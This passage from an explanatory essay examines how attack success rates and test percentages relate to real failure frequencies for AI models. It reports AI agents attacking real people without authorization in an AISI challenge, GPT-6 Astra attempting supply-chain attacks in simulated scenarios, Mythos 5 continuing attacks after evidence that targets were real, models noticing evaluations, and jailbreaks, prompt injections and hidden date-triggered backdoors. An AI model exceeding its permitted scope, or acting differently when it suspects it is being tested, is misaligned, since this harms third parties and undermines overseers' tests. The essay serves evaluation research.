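The 100% is a collective rate, so it works like a best-of-K rate with people in place of tries. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one of them would succeed with probability 0.993.

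### From a working attack to a number of failures

Converting an attack success rate into a frequency requires the share of conversations that are attacks, as the earlier example showed. When attackers can learn and share what they find, that share changes over time. The number of harmful responses that an attack causes is then roughly

number of attackers × tries per attacker × success per try, added up over every day until the developer fixes the fault.

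Suppose a jailbreak works on 90% of tries. Ten people use it on the day it appears, the number of users doubles every day, and each user makes five tries a day. The jailbreak causes about 315 harmful responses if the developer fixes the fault after three days, and about 46,000 if the fix takes ten days. Its success rate on a benchmark would be 90% in both cases.

The effort an attack takes also affects how many people attempt it. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for a model's safety rules, but needed several hours for later generations of models. They found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested. The worst-case result is therefore the same for the older and newer models if the attacker has unlimited time, although far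 fewer people will spend several hours on an attack than a few minutes. But if the first attacker publishes the jailbreak, others can use it without spending those hours.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignore how much computation an attack takes. They want to know whether a defence works at all, and they don't consider it secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. This is a reasonable standard for a defence, but it means their success rates leave out one of the quantities that a failure rate depends on.

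Attackers also differ in skill and knowledge. Against MELON, the automated search by Nasr and colleagues had an ASR of 76% without any information about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of how it worked. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a more demanding attack on ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. An expert team at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access to the system, found two weaknesses that it at first thought were useless to an attacker. The team eventually combined them with another technique in an attack that succeeded about half the time.

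That 50% is the success rate of one finished attack, and the number of failures it could cause depends on who else discovers it.

The number of attackers matters even when a single success would be a catastrophe. Suppose each capable attacker has a 5% chance of succeeding before the developer closes the route. The chance of catastrophe is then 5% with one such attacker and 99.4% with 100 who act independently. A developer should close the route in both cases, but a government deciding whether to evacuate a city would need to know how many attackers there were.

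### One model, several percentages

Developers sometimes publish attack results and estimates for ordinary use in the same document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, compares GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several tests of both kinds.

In its test closest to ordinary use, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had each of the two models write a new one, while another model simulated the tools. A monitoring model rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

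The table sets this result beside three tests that OpenAI or its partners made deliberately difficult.

| Test | What the percentage is a share of | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections collected by the security company Gray Swan | Attackers' goals reached at least once in 15 attempts (estimated) | 8.5% | 27.0% |
| Office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions | Tasks with an unintended harmful outcome, without the usual confirmation policy | 3.4% | 18.8% |
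| Very hard hacking problems with a forbidden shortcut planted nearby | Runs in which the model attacked the shortcut | 0% | 55.4% |
| Simulated Codex traffic | Tasks flagged at severity 3 or above | 0.063% | 0.135% |

Astra's figure for prompt injections is about 135 times its figure for Codex traffic, but this ratio doesn't measure how much an attack raises Astra's chance of failing. The prompt injection test counts cases in which an outsider takes control of the model, and it allows 15 attempts per goal. The Codex test counts cases in which the model oversteps on its own, and it allows one response per task.

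To add the two kinds of failure, OpenAI would need to know how often Codex reads a hidden instruction. If this happened in one task in 100,000, injections would cause failures in at most 0.001% of tasks. If it happened in one task in 100, injections could easily cause more failures than Astra's own overreach.

The 1,810 injections are also a fixed collection, so they measure how well Astra resists attacks that people had already devised. The results from Nasr and colleagues are a reason to expect that someone who designs new attacks for Astra would succeed more often.

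The Codex figure has the form of a failure rate, since it is the share of failures among tasks from a stated source. It is based on 34 flags, so the 95% interval from sampling error alone is roughly 0.043% to 0.088%. Neither model received a flag at severity 4, the highest level. By the rule of three, Astra's true rate of such flags on these tasks is probably below one in 18,000, but that could still mean about 55 in a million tasks.

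Errors by the monitoring model could matter more than chance. Wrongly flagging one harmless task in 2,000 would alone produce 27 flags. The simulation was also imperfect. A judge model comparing Astra's simulated turns with the originals mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI removed tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol.

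OpenAI cautions that its internal traffic differs from what outside customers send, so the result is more informative about its own use of Astra than about the public's. For another set of tests, built from difficult real conversations, OpenAI writes that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic".

### A rate inside a constructed test

Astra did better than Sol on every test in that table, but much worse on a test by UK AISI. In this test, the testers choose a situation that may lead the model to attack someone, and no outsider attacks the model itself.

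The idea came partly from an incident that UK AISI discovered in July 2026, in which AI agents acted without authorization against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity challenge. They did so in 10 of the challenge's 122 runs. Of the 19 actions AISI recorded, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to study such behavior safely. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. The researchers had a language model write 100 scenarios and told it what kinds of situation were likely to provoke the behavior. In each scenario, the model under test faces a difficult hacking challenge, its earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be on by accident. They ran each scenario five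 times, with other models simulating the internet, and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block harmful hacking.

Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, tested on fewer scenarios, never tried to. Some runs ended while the model was still stuck on an earlier step, so Souly and colleagues regard these percentages as lower bounds on what longer runs of the same test would show.

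The 29.2% is a share of runs in scenarios designed to provoke this behavior, with a safeguard switched off. To turn it into a frequency in use, one would need two more numbers:

frequency = share of tasks that create such a situation × 0.292 × share of attempts that get past the safeguards.

If one agent task in a million created such a situation, and safeguards stopped nine attempts in ten, there would be one attack in about 34 million tasks. Both figures are invented, and AISI's test doesn't measure either. The chance of an attack in a real situation of this kind could also differ from 0.292.

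The test's original instructions listed the permitted targets but didn't explicitly rule out everything else. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early tests and added one line saying that anything not listed was out of scope. Runs with unauthorized attack activity fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49.

OpenAI reports that in an earlier version of AISI's test, Astra showed the behavior in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly addressed internet access. AISI made its simulation more realistic after early testing, which may partly explain the rise from 12% to 29%. The two versions also may not have counted exactly the same actions.

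OpenAI's hacking test and AISI's both give a model a very hard hacking problem and record whether it attacks something outside its assignment. Sol did so in 55.4% of runs on OpenAI's test and 6.3% on AISI's, while Astra did so in none on OpenAI's and 29.2% on AISI's. The tests rank the two models in opposite orders, so neither test's percentages can be taken as a model's general tendency to respect limits.

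Souly and colleagues think the main limitation is that Astra often reasoned about whether its environment was real. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the test overstates the danger. In the July incident, however, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them, which is a reason not to rely on this explanation.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined that case by resuming the task in a simulation with an edited summary of the model's earlier work. The edits added evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 edits, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample, although when asked directly it usually answered that this would harm a real person. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

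Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible advice, and it doesn't depend on how often the behavior occurs.

### Using an estimate to look for hidden triggers

Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's research, argued that the worst case is a reason to estimate probabilities as well as to search for failures. He described the problem as one of worst-case rather than average-case behavior because rare failures can become common when the inputs change.

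His example is a model that checks in every conversation whether the year is 2032. It behaves perfectly in any other year but does something completely different in 2032. A tester who relies on search has to write an input that convinces the model that 2032 has arrived. Changing the dates on some newspaper articles may not be enough, because a capable model could notice other details that don't fit, such as the wrong president.

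Hilton proposes leaving such details random. The tester doesn't know who will be president in 2032, but can build a distribution of articles with many different names, and do the same for other details. Some combination in that distribution may be convincing enough to trigger the failure. An estimation method that examines the model's internal workings could then detect that the failure has a probability above zero, even though nobody has found the combination. The developer could reject the model in favour of one without the trigger.

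Suppose the model checks ten details, the tester gives each one 100 equally likely values, and only one combination is convincing. The failure then has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so random sampling would practically never find it. A search guided only by whether the model misbehaved would do no better, because getting nine details right gives the same result as getting none right.

An audience member asked why, if the worry is that inputs will change, the probability of failure on an ordinary distribution should represent what happens on a more adversarial one. Hilton replied that any kind of adversarial training has the same problem, because developers always have to think of plausible situations in which the model might fail. Estimation generalizes this by letting them propose a whole distribution of situations instead of a single input. He added that he wasn't sure this was a very good answer.

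The lower bound from a single failing input provides a partial answer when turned around. If r is the failure rate under D, every input that D can produce satisfies

p(x) ≤ r / D(x).

If a tester could establish that r is at most 10⁻³⁰, an input with a probability of 10⁻²⁶ under D could fail at most once in 10,000 responses on average, however often an attacker sent it. A small enough failure rate on a broad distribution therefore limits the worst case, but only among inputs that D can produce. If the model also checks an eleventh detail, and the tester has fixed that detail at the wrong value, the failure has zero probability under D even though the trigger still exists.

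The objection is therefore right that an estimate can't cover situations outside the chosen distribution. Hilton's method would still make the tester's job easier, because describing a range of possible articles is easier than writing the one that works.

It is unclear whether any estimator can do this. Wu and Hilton's estimates were already rough on tiny models and at much larger probabilities, and the approach that did best in their tests, importance sampling, has to find failing inputs first. False alarms are also a problem, because a method that fits a bell curve to a model's activations gives some positive probability to almost any event, including one that can't happen. An estimate of 10⁻²⁰ would therefore be evidence of a trigger only if the same method gave a much lower figure for models without one.

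Another questioner asked whether the probability mattered at all, or only the discovery that the model was checking for 2032. Hilton answered that the method he has in mind would work by discovering such things. It might find three neurons that each detect one detail, and show that the model would misbehave if all three were active at once, without identifying an input that would activate any of them. This is still a search, but of the model's internal structure instead of possible prompts.

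The estimate would not predict how often the model fails for its users. With ten random details, the estimate would be 10⁻²⁰, but the model would never fail before 2032 and would fail in every conversation once 2032 began.
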